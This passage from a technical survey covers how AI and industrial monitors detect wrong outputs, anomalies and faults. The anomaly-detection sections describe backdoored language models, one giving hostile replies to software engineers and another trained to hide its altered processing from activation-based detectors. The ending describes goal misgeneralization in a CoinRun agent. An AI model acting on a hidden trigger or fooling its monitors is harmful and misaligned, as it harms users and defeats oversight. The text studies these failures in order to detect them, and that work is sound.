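Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters. Besides PriceTag and the task with names, they used RAVEL, in which the model names the country a city is in, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In the fifth task, UnlearnHP, the model is told to pretend it does not know the Harry Potter books. The researchers located the variables using ordinary questions, then changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the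 currency sign or the language of the names. These changes made the model less accurate; rephrasing the task with names, for instance, lowered its accuracy from 98 to 71 per cent.

Two older kinds of method served as baselines. Confidence scores use the softmax probabilities of the words in the answer. Probes are linear classifiers trained on the network's activations to separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

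| Task and change | Best confidence score | Probe at the end of the question | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Unrepeated name, names in Chinese | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| RAVEL, unusual example cities | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| MMLU, misleading extra option | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
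| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of ten such tests, and Huang and colleagues report an average AUROC gain of 13.84 per cent over earlier methods on shifted inputs. The advantage largely disappears on ordinary questions, where the probe scored 0.96 on PriceTag and 0.94 on UnlearnHP, compared with 0.91 and 0.92 for counterfactual simulation.

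In a further experiment on RAVEL, the gap between the confidence score and counterfactual simulation widened as inputs became more unusual. Each question came with two example cities from one country. The model answered 89 per cent of questions correctly when the examples came from Vietnam and 72 per cent when they came from Suriname. One version of the confidence score fell from 0.90 with the Vietnamese examples to 0.69 with the Surinamese ones, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

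Value probing performed much worse. Like the MSP detector, it uses the highest class probability, so it may also be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

### What the internal check requires

Counterfactual simulation requires knowing an algorithm for the task and where the network represents that algorithm's variables. The algorithm for PriceTag is fully known, but a two-line program could do that task without a language model. For the harder tasks that people would use a language model for, the known algorithm is only partial. For MMLU, it covers how the model chooses among lettered options but not subject knowledge such as law or algebra, which probably explains the small gain. The search method also assumes that a variable lies along straight directions in activation space, which is not always true.

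The check can also miss a wrong answer when the network computes a variable clearly but incorrectly. Suppose the network mistakes the second name for the unrepeated one and answers accordingly. If the monitor infers the variable's value from that answer, every transplant matches it and the score is high, because the two things being compared share the same error, as in the moved camera example. Huang and colleagues found a related problem in early layers, where some located variables had strong effects but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the network computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right.

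Counterfactual simulation is also limited by the computation it needs. A confidence score takes one run of the network for each word or word piece in the answer. Counterfactual simulation with k transplants takes k times as many, so ten transplants of a 98-piece answer take 980 runs instead of 98. For this reason, Huang and colleagues did not run it on a model with 70 billion parameters. However, the method needs no examples of wrong answers for training, which helps when errors are rare.

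A variable located in the network may also be valid for only some inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained a small language model on a logic task in which the answer is true if A and B are both true, or if C is true. The model was right 99.7 per cent of the time. At one location, swaps intended to transfer the final answer succeeded in about 78 per cent of cases, a result that alone has many possible explanations.

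The researchers collected inputs for which nearly all swaps worked in both directions. In most of these inputs, A and B were not both true, so the answer was C. The location therefore seems to hold C rather than the final answer. A quick calculation supports this. If A, B and C are each true half the time and the location holds only C, swaps between random inputs should succeed 81 per cent of the time.

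Li, Tan and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. A monitor could use such a classifier to mark the tested region of an internal check and withhold the correctness score for inputs where the located variable is known to be unreliable, much as the valve monitor does for openings above 88.

### Detecting unusual processing without a causal model

In mechanistic anomaly detection, a detector learns from trusted examples how a network normally processes inputs and flags inputs that the network processes differently. This method does not need a stated algorithm. The 2019 survey describes an early version, which stores the activation patterns that occur in training and rejects a decision if its pattern is not among them.

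*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested many detectors on models with a deliberate flaw. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a question mentioned a name from one set, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it mentioned a name from another set, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy Alice-type questions, then had to pick out the Bob-type questions among hard questions with new names.

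The main group of detectors saw no test data in advance. The best of them had an average AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama, but the averages conceal large differences between tasks:

| Task | Best result for Mistral | Best result for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Population of cities | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.57 |

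These figures overstate how well the method works because they show whichever detector turned out best on each task. Llama had not learned the faulty behaviour on the science questions, so there was little to detect. It had learned the behaviour for population and sentiment, but detection was still poor. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

Trying more kinds of detector had limited benefit. Those based on activations gave nearly the same results, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. Another kind estimates how much each part of the network influences the answer. Its results were less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds brought no improvement.

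An alarm does not mean that the answer is wrong, because the faulty rule often gives the right answer and detectors flagged those cases about as well as the others. For one Mistral detector, the AUROC was 0.84 where the two rules agreed and 0.81 where they disagreed. An earlier version of the test with only two names was easier in most cases, which suggests that some detectors had been reacting to the name itself.

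### Tracing an answer to trusted examples

An attacker can also fool detectors that use activations by training a model to make abnormal processing look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that does not use activations. It makes many slightly altered copies of the network and measures how the alterations affect the network's behavior on different inputs. If two inputs rely on the same processing, an alteration that disrupts one should disrupt the other.

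The disruption is measured by the loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the altered copy gives to the answer. For the new input, this is the network's own original answer, so nobody has to know the right one. The basic score is the average correlation between its losses and those of the trusted examples. With four copies and one trusted photograph, the losses might be:

| Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with the trusted photograph |
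|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted photograph | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ordinary new photograph | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Photograph with a hidden trigger | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method mainly on backdoors, behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and sets off with a trigger. For image networks, they rated defences by

rating = (drop in the attack's success rate − drop in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2

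where a negative drop counts as zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success from 100 to 10 per cent and costs 4 points of accuracy scores 0.93, which was the average for the best version of their method that judges images one at a time. The best rival averaged 0.83. These averages are for networks in which 5 per cent of the training images carried the trigger. At 0.1 per cent, the figures were only 0.63 and 0.59. They also chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which a plant operator who does not know which images carry a trigger could not do.

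In one test, a language model gave a hostile reply whenever the user's biography identified them as a software engineer. The new method detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.98, while the best of four methods based on activations reached 0.76. When the attacker had also trained the model to hide the difference in its activations, the new method reached 1.00 and the best activation-based method 0.91.

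The evidence on OOD inputs is preliminary. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, house numbers from SVHN formed clusters separate from ordinary images, and the method was competitive on a standard OOD benchmark. The method takes a lot of computation because every altered copy has to process the inputs, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a less demanding detector first and using theirs only on the suspicious cases. It also needs trusted examples for which both the answer and the processing are normal. Performance declined gradually as the share of the trusted set carrying the same trigger rose to 5 per cent.

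A low correlation does not identify which variable or relation is at fault, so somebody still has to investigate what is unusual about the input. Detectors of this kind may also miss the moved camera. The network measures the two columns in the enlarged picture as usual, so its processing may look normal even though both readings are 20 per cent too high.

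## Checking predictions against what happens next

A system that acts, or that watches a process over time, can predict the next state, wait for it to arrive, and score the difference:

error = (observed next value − predicted next value) / standard deviation of the prediction

Checking a prediction against what happens next gives a conditional score whose parents come from earlier time steps. Each step provides a new test without anyone having to label data, whereas the previous section compared a single estimate with its causes.

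A system that chooses its own actions can learn more from its errors than a passive observer can. For example, its actions can help it choose among the three chains that fit the valve plant's past readings equally well. Suppose a controller sets the valve to 60 and the flow is then 121. The chain V → F → D predicted 120, give or take 5, and the other two predicted 100, give or take 20.6. The reading is about 7 times as probable under the first chain as under either of the others, and three such results would put the odds at about 300 to 1.

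The monitor also has to predict far enough ahead. Suppose a tank leaks one litre a minute, the known inflow and outflow are exact, and the level gauge has an error with a standard deviation of 5 litres. A prediction for the next minute, made from the latest reading, will be off by 1 litre on average. Both readings contain gauge error, so the difference between the prediction and the next reading has a standard deviation of about 7 litres, which hides the leak. A prediction for an hour ahead will be off by 60 litres on average with the same standard deviation, so the leak shows up as an error of more than 8 standard deviations. Forecasts usually get less accurate further ahead, so it makes sense to check predictions at several horizons.

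Short predictions can also make a bad model look good. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) compared models of simulated systems with ten variables. When predicting one step ahead, two of the models had nearly the same mean squared error, 0.030 and 0.033, because most of the error came from noise that no model could predict. When they predicted three steps ahead and were compared with the true course without noise, their errors were 0.009 and 0.032. A real plant has no noise-free course to compare with, but averaging over many forecasts would serve a similar purpose.

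### Rules with preconditions and effects

*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, a system built for simple grid games. WorldCloner predicts with explicit rules and chooses its actions with a neural network. Each rule has a precondition on the state, an action, and an effect, which is the difference between the states before and after the action. For example, one rule covers unlocking a door from position (3, 5).

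The precondition gives a range for each feature of the state. After every action, the program compares the result with its rules and does one of four things:

1. If a rule covers the state and the action and has the right effect, it leaves the rules alone.
2. If a rule has the right action and effect but does not cover the state, it widens the rule's ranges to include it.
3. If a rule covers the state and the action but has the wrong effect, it splits the rule's range and accounts for the new case separately.
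4. If no rule fits, it writes a new one that covers exactly this state.

The widening step produces general rules quickly, but those rules can cover many untested positions. An agent that has moved right from (1, 1) and from (8, 8) gets a rule for all 64 positions in the square between them, after testing only two. If one of the other 62 has a wall beside it, the first bump will break the rule even though nothing has changed. Storing a count of visits with each rule would reveal such coverage gaps.

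After training, WorldCloner treats a broken rule as a sign that the world has changed. In one test, a door that used to open with a yellow key now opens only with a blue one. When the agent uses the yellow key and the door stays shut, the broken rule shows exactly which prediction failed. WorldCloner corrects the rule after this one observation, then uses the corrected rules to simulate games for the neural network to practise in. Balloch and colleagues report that WorldCloner needed fewer real interactions to adapt than either a learner without a world model or one with a neural world model. This result measures recovery, and a system could recover quickly while raising many false alarms.

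A lock that sticks one time in ten would violate a simple rule that often, causing false alarms. Waiting for two violations in a row cuts the false alarm rate to one in a hundred, if the failures are independent, but detecting a real change then takes one more attempt. WorldCloner can also hold several rules with the same precondition and different effects, so that a stuck lock is one of the expected outcomes.

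Correcting rules automatically is risky outside a game. If a flow meter sticks at 100, a program that treats every observation as correct will learn that the valve no longer affects the flow, and the alarm will stop. For real equipment, a person should decide whether the rule or the meter is wrong (see "Using alarms to find missing causes").

Some changes never produce an outcome that contradicts the agent's rules. In another test, lava that used to end the game becomes safe to walk on. An agent that has learned to avoid lava never steps on it, so it may keep the old rule indefinitely.

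These rules are only partly causal. The agent chose the action, so the effect is usually a real consequence of it. But a new rule records the exact value of every feature, and further experience removes only some of the irrelevant ones. The rules therefore describe the circumstances in which an effect occurred without identifying which of them caused it.

### Divergence in a learned world model

A neural world model replaces the rules with a latent state, a short list of numbers that an encoder network computes from each observation. From the current latent state and the action, the model predicts a distribution p for the next latent state. When the next observation arrives, the encoder produces a second distribution q. The KL divergence between them measures the surprise. For a single Gaussian number it is

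KL(q‖p) = ln(σ_p / σ_q) + (σ_q² + (μ_q − μ_p)²) / (2σ_p²) − ½

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. If p has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and q has standard deviation 0.5, the divergence is 0.3 when q is centred on 0 and 4.8 when it is centred on 3. One of Madapathi's models includes this divergence in its training loss, so it should be small on ordinary data, and a sudden rise could set off an alarm.

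This approach works on raw pictures and needs no list of variables. But unlike a broken rule, the divergence doesn't identify which relation failed, and a latent value may not correspond to anything an engineer would recognise. Madapathi found that applying safety limits directly to latent values gave two neural models violation rates of 24 and 50 per cent. There were no violations when the same models first converted their predictions back into observed variables. The divergence may also stay low because the encoder drops the feature that changed, as happened with the missing wheel feature in the car and truck example.

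### Causal structure in sensor streams

Two systems from 2026 apply prediction checks to streams of sensor readings and use some form of causal structure.

In *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Khosravinia, Gama and Veloso (2026) first run an algorithm called PCMCI on ordinary data to find earlier readings that remain statistically linked to a variable after allowing for other candidate causes. The result is a graph with arrows such as "this pump two steps ago → this tank level now". Each variable then gets its own neural network, which takes as input mainly the readings with arrows pointing to that variable and predicts a Gaussian distribution for its next reading. The anomaly score is minus the log of the probability density at the observed value, combined over all variables. A second path adds input from other variables, with a weight of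 about 2 per cent, and the system reduces this weight if the score starts to depend on them too much.

The tests used two collections of server measurements, ASD and SMD, and SWaT, a small water treatment plant that researchers attacked on purpose. The scores are F1, which balances the share of alarms that are right against the share of anomalies found:

| Graph | ASD | SMD | SWaT |
|---|---|---|---|
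| Learned by PCMCI | 96.2 | 95.3 | 83.9 |
| A quarter of the arrows removed | 91.1 | 89.8 | 80.1 |
| Half of the arrows removed | 88.5 | 85.3 | 77.0 |
| Every possible arrow | 91.8 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| Best rival detector, without this graph | 95.8 | 94.9 | 81.6 |

The graph matters a great deal within this design. But the best competing methods come within 0.4 to 2.3 points without it, so the graph may help largely by compensating for a network that performs poorly with many inputs. The comparisons did not include an equally sparse graph chosen by plain correlation, which would have helped show whether the benefit comes from causal structure or just from using fewer inputs. Khosravinia and colleagues call the graph a structural prior and do not claim that its arrows represent true causes.

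The other system, CAAD, uses Granger causality. One variable Granger-causes another if its past values improve forecasts of the other beyond what the rest of the data allow. Because this definition is about prediction over time, two variables can meet it through a hidden common cause, such as the production schedule. If the schedule opens the valve and starts a heater five minutes later, the valve Granger-causes the temperature. A monitor that relied on this relationship would work well until somebody turned the valve by hand, and would then report a fault in the heater.

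Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *CAAD*, combine two scores. The first is the prediction error, averaged over the tenth of the variables with the largest errors. For the second, the program measures how strongly each input affects each forecast, by taking the gradient of the forecast, and compares the resulting table of influences with the usual one. The total is

score = error score + λ × max(0, influence score − τ)

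where τ is a high percentile of the influence score and λ sets its weight. The forecasts use both a fine and a coarse time scale. Besides SWaT and SMD, the tests covered PSM, a set of server measurements from eBay, and CATSv2, which is synthetic. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Data | Best rival | One time scale | Two time scales, λ = 0 | Two time scales, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
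| SWaT | 0.324 | 0.784 | 0.952 | 0.962 |
| PSM | 0.436 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| CATSv2 | 0.262 | 0.238 | 0.330 | 0.330 |
| SMD | 0.191 | 0.014 | 0.170 | 0.170 |

The paper's main comparison gives 0.362 for PSM. The second time scale accounts for most of the improvement, while the explicit comparison of influences adds 0.01 on SWaT and almost nothing elsewhere. The comparison of influences helped more on a fifth data set, from cloud computing, where precision rose nearly fourfold to 0.68. Measures that do not depend on a threshold hardly changed on that data set, so a different threshold might have had much the same effect. The second term can also never lower the total, so it reduces false alarms only if the threshold rises too.

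The lead on SWaT also calls for caution. Wang and colleagues took the scores for competing methods from another paper's benchmark, while CAAD used only 30 of the plant's 51 sensors, with readings averaged over minutes and hours. The results in the two 2026 papers can't be compared with each other either. TranAD, a competing method in both, has an F1 of 0.82 on SWaT in one and 0.32 in the other, which suggests that the papers count detections differently.

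### Delayed effects

A wrong prediction about a slow process can't be detected until the effect is due. If a tank takes twenty minutes to warm after a valve moves, a check after one minute will pass whether or not the heating works. The monitor therefore has to store each prediction with the time to check it. Operators may have made ten other changes by then, so the monitor must also record which action each prediction belongs to.

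A model can't capture delays longer than its memory. On SWaT, which has a reading every second, the PCMCI search covered delays of up to seven seconds, and the forecasting networks used at most the previous 19 seconds of data. A tank takes longer than that to fill. However, raising the limit from 7 steps to 12 on the server data lowered F1 slightly. CAAD's second, coarser scale covers 24 hourly values on SWaT, which may be one reason it helped so much there.

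A long window causes a different problem after a fault ends. CAAD's fine windows on three of the data sets hold 60 or 100 readings, so a faulty reading keeps affecting forecasts for that many steps after the process recovers. Wang and colleagues show a case in which the error score stayed above its threshold after the signal had returned to normal, while the influence score stayed flat.

### State that nobody records

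As in the hospital example, a hidden cause can make predictions fail when a system starts to act. Suppose flow depends on the valve and on supply pressure P, which the model does not include:

F = 2V + 10P + noise

Pressure, P, is measured from its average and has a standard deviation of 1. Operators used to watch a pressure gauge and open the valve by 8 units for every unit that pressure fell. Because of this habit, the logs show flow rising by only 1.2 for each unit of valve opening. An automatic controller then replaces the operators and sets the valve to 70 regardless of pressure. A model fitted to the logs predicts a flow of 124, but the average flow will be 140. The monitor therefore reports a broken mechanism, although the pipe still works the same way.

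Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, prove a lower bound on such an error. Once the system acts, even the best predictor fitted to observations has an average squared error of at least the square of the difference between the two predictions. Here that is 16², or 256. In their simulations, strengthening a hidden common cause raised the squared error of a model fitted to past sequences from 0.043 to 16.3, while a model that knew the true causal structure stayed near 0.040. The gap between the two models' errors narrowed when the recorded variables revealed more about the hidden cause.

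Madapathi points out, however, that a system can learn the right predictions from ordinary training on its logs, without a causal model, if it has access to its own action and the full state, and nothing unrecorded influences both the action and the outcome. A controller that sometimes sets the valve at random, within safe limits, would collect such data.

### Harm that comes before the mismatch

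Comparing a prediction with the outcome does not undo any harm the action has caused. Madapathi gives the example of a program that changes a database and silently removes a constraint that other services depend on. The command succeeds, and the damage appears one or two steps later. For such actions, the forward model, which predicts the next state, has to be used before acting as well as after.

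Madapathi's planner simulates each candidate action for three steps, rejects those that would cross a safety limit, and picks the most useful of the rest. If none remain, it leaves the decision to somebody else. The planner does not score the outcome afterwards.

The first version of the paper claimed that a causal forward model reduced safety violations by a factor of 36, from 18 per cent with a Transformer to 0.5 per cent. The version of October 2026 withdraws this claim because the causal model had learned a graph with no arrows in every run. The first version had reported a distance of 8 from the true graph, counting missing and surplus arrows, and treated this as a sign of success. But the true graph had 8 arrows, so an empty graph also has a distance of 8. The arrows' values had started at the cut-off for being counted, and the training penalties pushed all of them below it.

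The test did not expose the error because every action set the safety variable or the goal variable directly, so a model needed to know only that setting a variable to 2 makes it 2. The unsafe values also ran from 1.6 to 2.5, outside the training range, which ended at 1.5, and the Transformer extrapolated badly. When Madapathi moved the unsafe values inside the range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6 to 2.0 per cent, and two other models without a causal graph had no violations.

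The corrected tests use seven simulated systems in which the harm occurs downstream of the action. The score is the excess violation rate, where 0 matches a planner that knows the true mechanisms and 1 matches a planner that ignores the effects of actions. In one system, for example, these two planners had violation rates of 11.0 and 31.7 per cent. The causal model's rate was 15.3 per cent, for an excess of 0.21. Averages over the systems were:

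| Forward model | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set | 20 variables, one set | 20 variables, two set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism per observed variable, learned graph | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| The same, with every arrow kept | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| The same, with the true graph | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Best model without causal structure | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
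| Causal structure on learned latent variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The causal structure helped most with actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training, and in the larger systems. When an action set only one variable in a ten-variable system, the advantage over the best competing method was within the noise. Keeping every arrow in the graph removed most of the benefit in three of the four columns, so the sparse graph does seem to matter here. The program recovered that graph without error in the ten-variable systems.

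The same structure gave worse results than no structure when the program had to learn its own variables. In that case, an action that sets the third observed variable changes the third latent number, and the two may not correspond. The best competing models in the table also received a correction for actions. Madapathi had each one predict the next state as if no action had been taken, then overwrote the variables that the action sets. This correction needs no causal graph and improved every competing model.

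Even with the true graph, between a sixth and a third of the planner's excess violations remained. Madapathi attributes these to mechanisms fitted to noisy readings and to forecasts that start from a noisy state, and suggests safety margins that allow for uncertainty. The simulated systems follow the same kind of equations as the causal model, so real systems would probably be harder.

### Causal models for language-model agents

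Song and Cai study language-model agents that act through separate modules, such as payment and shipping in a shop. Their program, CausalCompose, checks an action's prerequisites, predicts its effects on other modules, and revises the action if those effects conflict with the goal. After the agent acts, the program subtracts the predicted state from the observed one and passes the difference to the agent for its next decision.

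They report the percentage of tasks completed in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and in two customer service tests from τ-bench:

| Agent | ALFWorld | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8 | 38.1 | 18.2 |
| World model of past sequences | 37.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| True causal graph supplied | 42.5 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| CausalCompose | 49.6 | 54.9 | 39.1 |

Song and Cai advise treating comparisons without confidence intervals as diagnostic. ALFWorld has 134 tasks, so if each figure comes from a single run, CausalCompose's lead over using no world model is only about 1.3 standard errors.

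Supplying the true graph made almost no difference in ALFWorld. In a τ-bench comparison, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate of an agent that already had the true graph from 45 to 75 per cent. In another comparison, immediate feedback raised success from 45 to 55 per cent. These percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests there may have been as few as 20 tasks. Madapathi's planner applied its forecasts mechanically, whereas a language model can be given the right graph and still not use it.

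CausalCompose learns its arrows by acting in one module and checking for a response in another. If it acts in a fifth of the trials and detects half of the responses, each trial reveals a true arrow with probability 0.1, and 50 trials will miss it only 0.5 per cent of the time. But the rule in the proof keeps an arrow after a single matching response, and the theorem limits only missed arrows, not false ones. If unrelated events produce a match in 2 per cent of trials, a false arrow has a 64 per cent chance of being accepted within 50 trials. The program also checks that responses recur with a consistent direction and delay. A monitor needs this check because a false arrow predicts effects that do not occur.

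## Setting the alarm threshold and measuring whether the alarm works

Every check described so far produces a score, and engineers have to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. The right threshold depends on how common misfits are and how people respond to alarms.

### A threshold from held-out data

The simplest method uses ordinary readings that the engineers kept out of the fitting. They score n such readings and take the k-th highest score as the threshold. A new reading from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold with probability

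k / (n + 1)

With 999 held-out readings and k = 10, the false alarm rate is 1 per cent. This rate holds even if the noise isn't Gaussian. It also holds if the mechanism is wrong, because a badly fitted rule gets a higher threshold.

The 1 per cent is an average over all the held-out samples the engineers might have drawn. The true rate for any one sample of 999 will usually lie between 0.5 and 1.7 per cent. With 99 readings and k = 1, the average is the same, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the true rate is above 3 per cent.

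Readings used to fit the rule are unsuitable for setting the threshold, because the rule fits them more closely than it fits new ones. If engineers fit 20 coefficients to 100 readings and set a 1 per cent threshold on the same readings, about 4 per cent of new ordinary readings will exceed it. Readings taken close together share the same weather and operators' habits, so holding out whole days is better than holding out scattered minutes. Undetected faults in the held-out data can also make the threshold too high. If 20 of the 999 held-out readings come from such a fault, they may be the 20 highest, and a threshold set at the tenth highest will then miss about half of all such faults.

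For the surprise index, the bound of 2^(−K) on the false-alarm rate gives a threshold without held-out data (K = 6.6 for a rate of at most 1 per cent), but the bound holds only if the fitted probabilities are right.

The guarantee holds only while new readings resemble the held-out ones. In the earlier example, where a new product keeps the valve around 80, a 1 per cent threshold on the valve's own score flags 66 per cent of readings. The threshold on the flow given the valve still flags 1 per cent if the rule and the noise stay the same, because that score doesn't depend on how often operators choose each opening. This advantage of conditional scores is smaller if the standard deviation of the noise is one tenth of the opening and the monitor ignores this, because the flow's false alarm rate then rises to about 8 per cent.

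*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's error rate relative to an operational profile, the probability of each input in use. False alarm rates should be defined the same way. A monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.5 per cent in summer and 4 per cent in winter averages 1.4 per cent if winter lasts a quarter of the year, but a plant that runs only in winter gets 4 per cent. Bensalem and colleagues also recommend estimating reliability from data recorded in use, since tests before deployment can't cover every uncertainty in an open environment.

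### How many alarms are right

Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are misfits, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of them with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are misfits and 90 of those raise an alarm. Of the 9,900 inputs that fit, 495 raise one as well. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15 per cent. In general,

share of alarms that are right = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

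where b is the base rate (the share of inputs that are misfits), r is the share of misfits caught and f is the false alarm rate.

A higher threshold makes alarms more trustworthy but misses more misfits. If the scores of misfits follow the same bell curve as ordinary scores, moved up by 2.9 standard deviations, the trade looks like this:

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Misfits caught, out of 100 | Alarms that are right |
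|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 90 | 15% |
| 1% | 99 | 73 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 44 | 81% |

If only one input in a thousand is a misfit, the share in the first row drops to 2 per cent. At the original base rate of 1 per cent, and using the average figures given earlier, about 2 or 8 per cent of the image detector CORE's alarms would be correct, depending on which kind of image counts as positive.

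A low share of correct alarms can still be acceptable. If missing a misfit is 50 times as bad as making an unnecessary check, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misfit is above 1 in 51. But operators who find nothing wrong after five alarms out of six may stop checking.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a University of York review (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), advises developers to specify a false positive rate at a stated true positive rate, instead of just asking for a robust detector. A specification should also state the expected base rate of misfits, because an alarm with the same two rates can be useful in one plant and useless in another. Engineers can estimate the base rate in use by investigating both the alarms and a random sample of unflagged readings, since the alarms don't include the misfits that the monitor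 missed.

### Testing many mechanisms at once

A monitor that scores each mechanism separately has many chances to be wrong. If it tests twenty independent mechanisms at 1 per cent each, the probability that an input which fits them all raises at least one alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the intended overall rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 1 per cent, each of the twenty mechanisms gets 0.05 per cent. On the scale of the conditional outlier score, the threshold rises from 4.6 to 7.6. The price is missed faults, especially small ones:

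| Size of the fault, in standard deviations of noise | Caught at 1% per mechanism | Caught at 0.05% per mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 92% | 70% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 99% |

The stricter threshold also needs at least 1,999 held-out readings instead of 99. An alternative is to record the highest of the twenty scores for each held-out reading and set a single threshold on those highest scores. That threshold is about as strict if the scores are independent, and less strict if they tend to rise together.

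Even after the correction, checking each variable's score separately can catch faults that the total misses. The corrected threshold for 40 variables is 8.3, so the earlier fault, which scored 9.7 but went undetected in the sum, would raise an alarm.

Repeated readings multiply the number of tests again. At one reading a minute, an overall false-alarm rate of 1 per cent still means 14 false alarms a day. Reducing that to one a week would require a rate of about one in 200,000 for each of the twenty mechanisms. Setting that threshold would take 140 days of held-out readings, and testing a single reading would detect only 29 per cent of faults of 4 standard deviations. Averaging several readings before testing is better for faults that last.

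### Building a fair test

A test of the monitor should change one thing at a time. The table shows four such changes in the valve plant, with results calculated from the model. The flow alarm tests the flow given the valve, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The coverage alarm sounds when the valve has fewer than ten past readings near its current value, which happens from just below 80 upwards. The last column shows the joint density test on V and F, with the same false alarm rate as the flow alarm.

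| Change | Correct warning | Flow alarm | Coverage alarm | Joint test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| The slope rises from 2 to 2.4 | Broken mechanism | 87% | 0.3% | 81% |
| A hidden pump adds 10 to the flow | Broken mechanism or missing cause | 28% | 0.3% | 20% |
| Operators keep the valve around 70, give or take 5 | None | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| The valve is at 98, where the flow levels off at 180 | Untested region | 73% | 100% | 100% |

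Engineers should report each row separately. The joint test catches an average of 67 per cent of the three real misfits, but the individual rates range from 20 to 100 per cent. Every alarm in the row for a valve around 70 is false, so a lower number is better there. In the last row, the coverage warning should replace the flow alarm.

The size of each change also affects how often the alarm goes off, so each test needs changes of several sizes. A hidden pump that adds 20 instead of 10 would set off the flow alarm 92 per cent of the time.

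Most plants can't break their equipment to test the alarm, but engineers can alter recorded data. To imitate a changed mechanism, they have to recalculate every variable the change would affect. If they raise the recorded flow without recalculating the pressure drop, they imitate a faulty meter instead of a changed mechanism.

Whoever tunes the monitor should not see some of the kinds of change it will be tested on. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, reports results separately for tasks that were and were not in a detector's training set. One detector's AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.761 on tasks outside its training set.

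Hodge and colleagues suggest three kinds of further test cases, with a traffic-sign detector for European roads as their example. The first is a sign outside the conditions the system was designed for, such as a Chinese sign. The second is a European sign that is within those conditions but has few examples in the training data. The third is a sign that the model may have failed to learn even though the data contain it. A coverage check on past data can detect a lack of examples, but it will miss a failure to learn from plentiful ones.

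### What a single AUROC leaves out

Developers often report one AUROC for separating two unrelated image collections, such as the CIFAR-10 photographs and the SVHN house numbers. AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, so it doesn't show how well a monitor works at the single threshold it uses. Suppose one detector's scores for ordinary inputs and misfits form two bell curves of equal width, with means 2.33 standard deviations apart. A second detector scores 90 per cent of misfits above every ordinary input and scores the rest like ordinary inputs. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the first catches 50 per cent of misfits and the second catches 90 per cent.

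AUROC also doesn't account for the base rate or show whether a warning identifies the right relation. Two unrelated collections differ in subject, colour and complexity, so a high score doesn't show which difference the detector picked up. Nor does it measure how the detector responds to harmless changes, such as a valve that operators keep around 70. Hodge and colleagues observe that results depend heavily on the choice of OOD samples.

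They also object to treating detection figures as a measure of safety. A system may handle an OOD input safely, and an input within its design conditions may be dangerous because the model never learned it properly.

### Alarms that come too late

An alarm may be correct but come after the mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) shows that agents can remain competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. One example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must reach a coin. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learns to collect it about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers move the coin, the agent jumps over it and continues to the right-hand wall.

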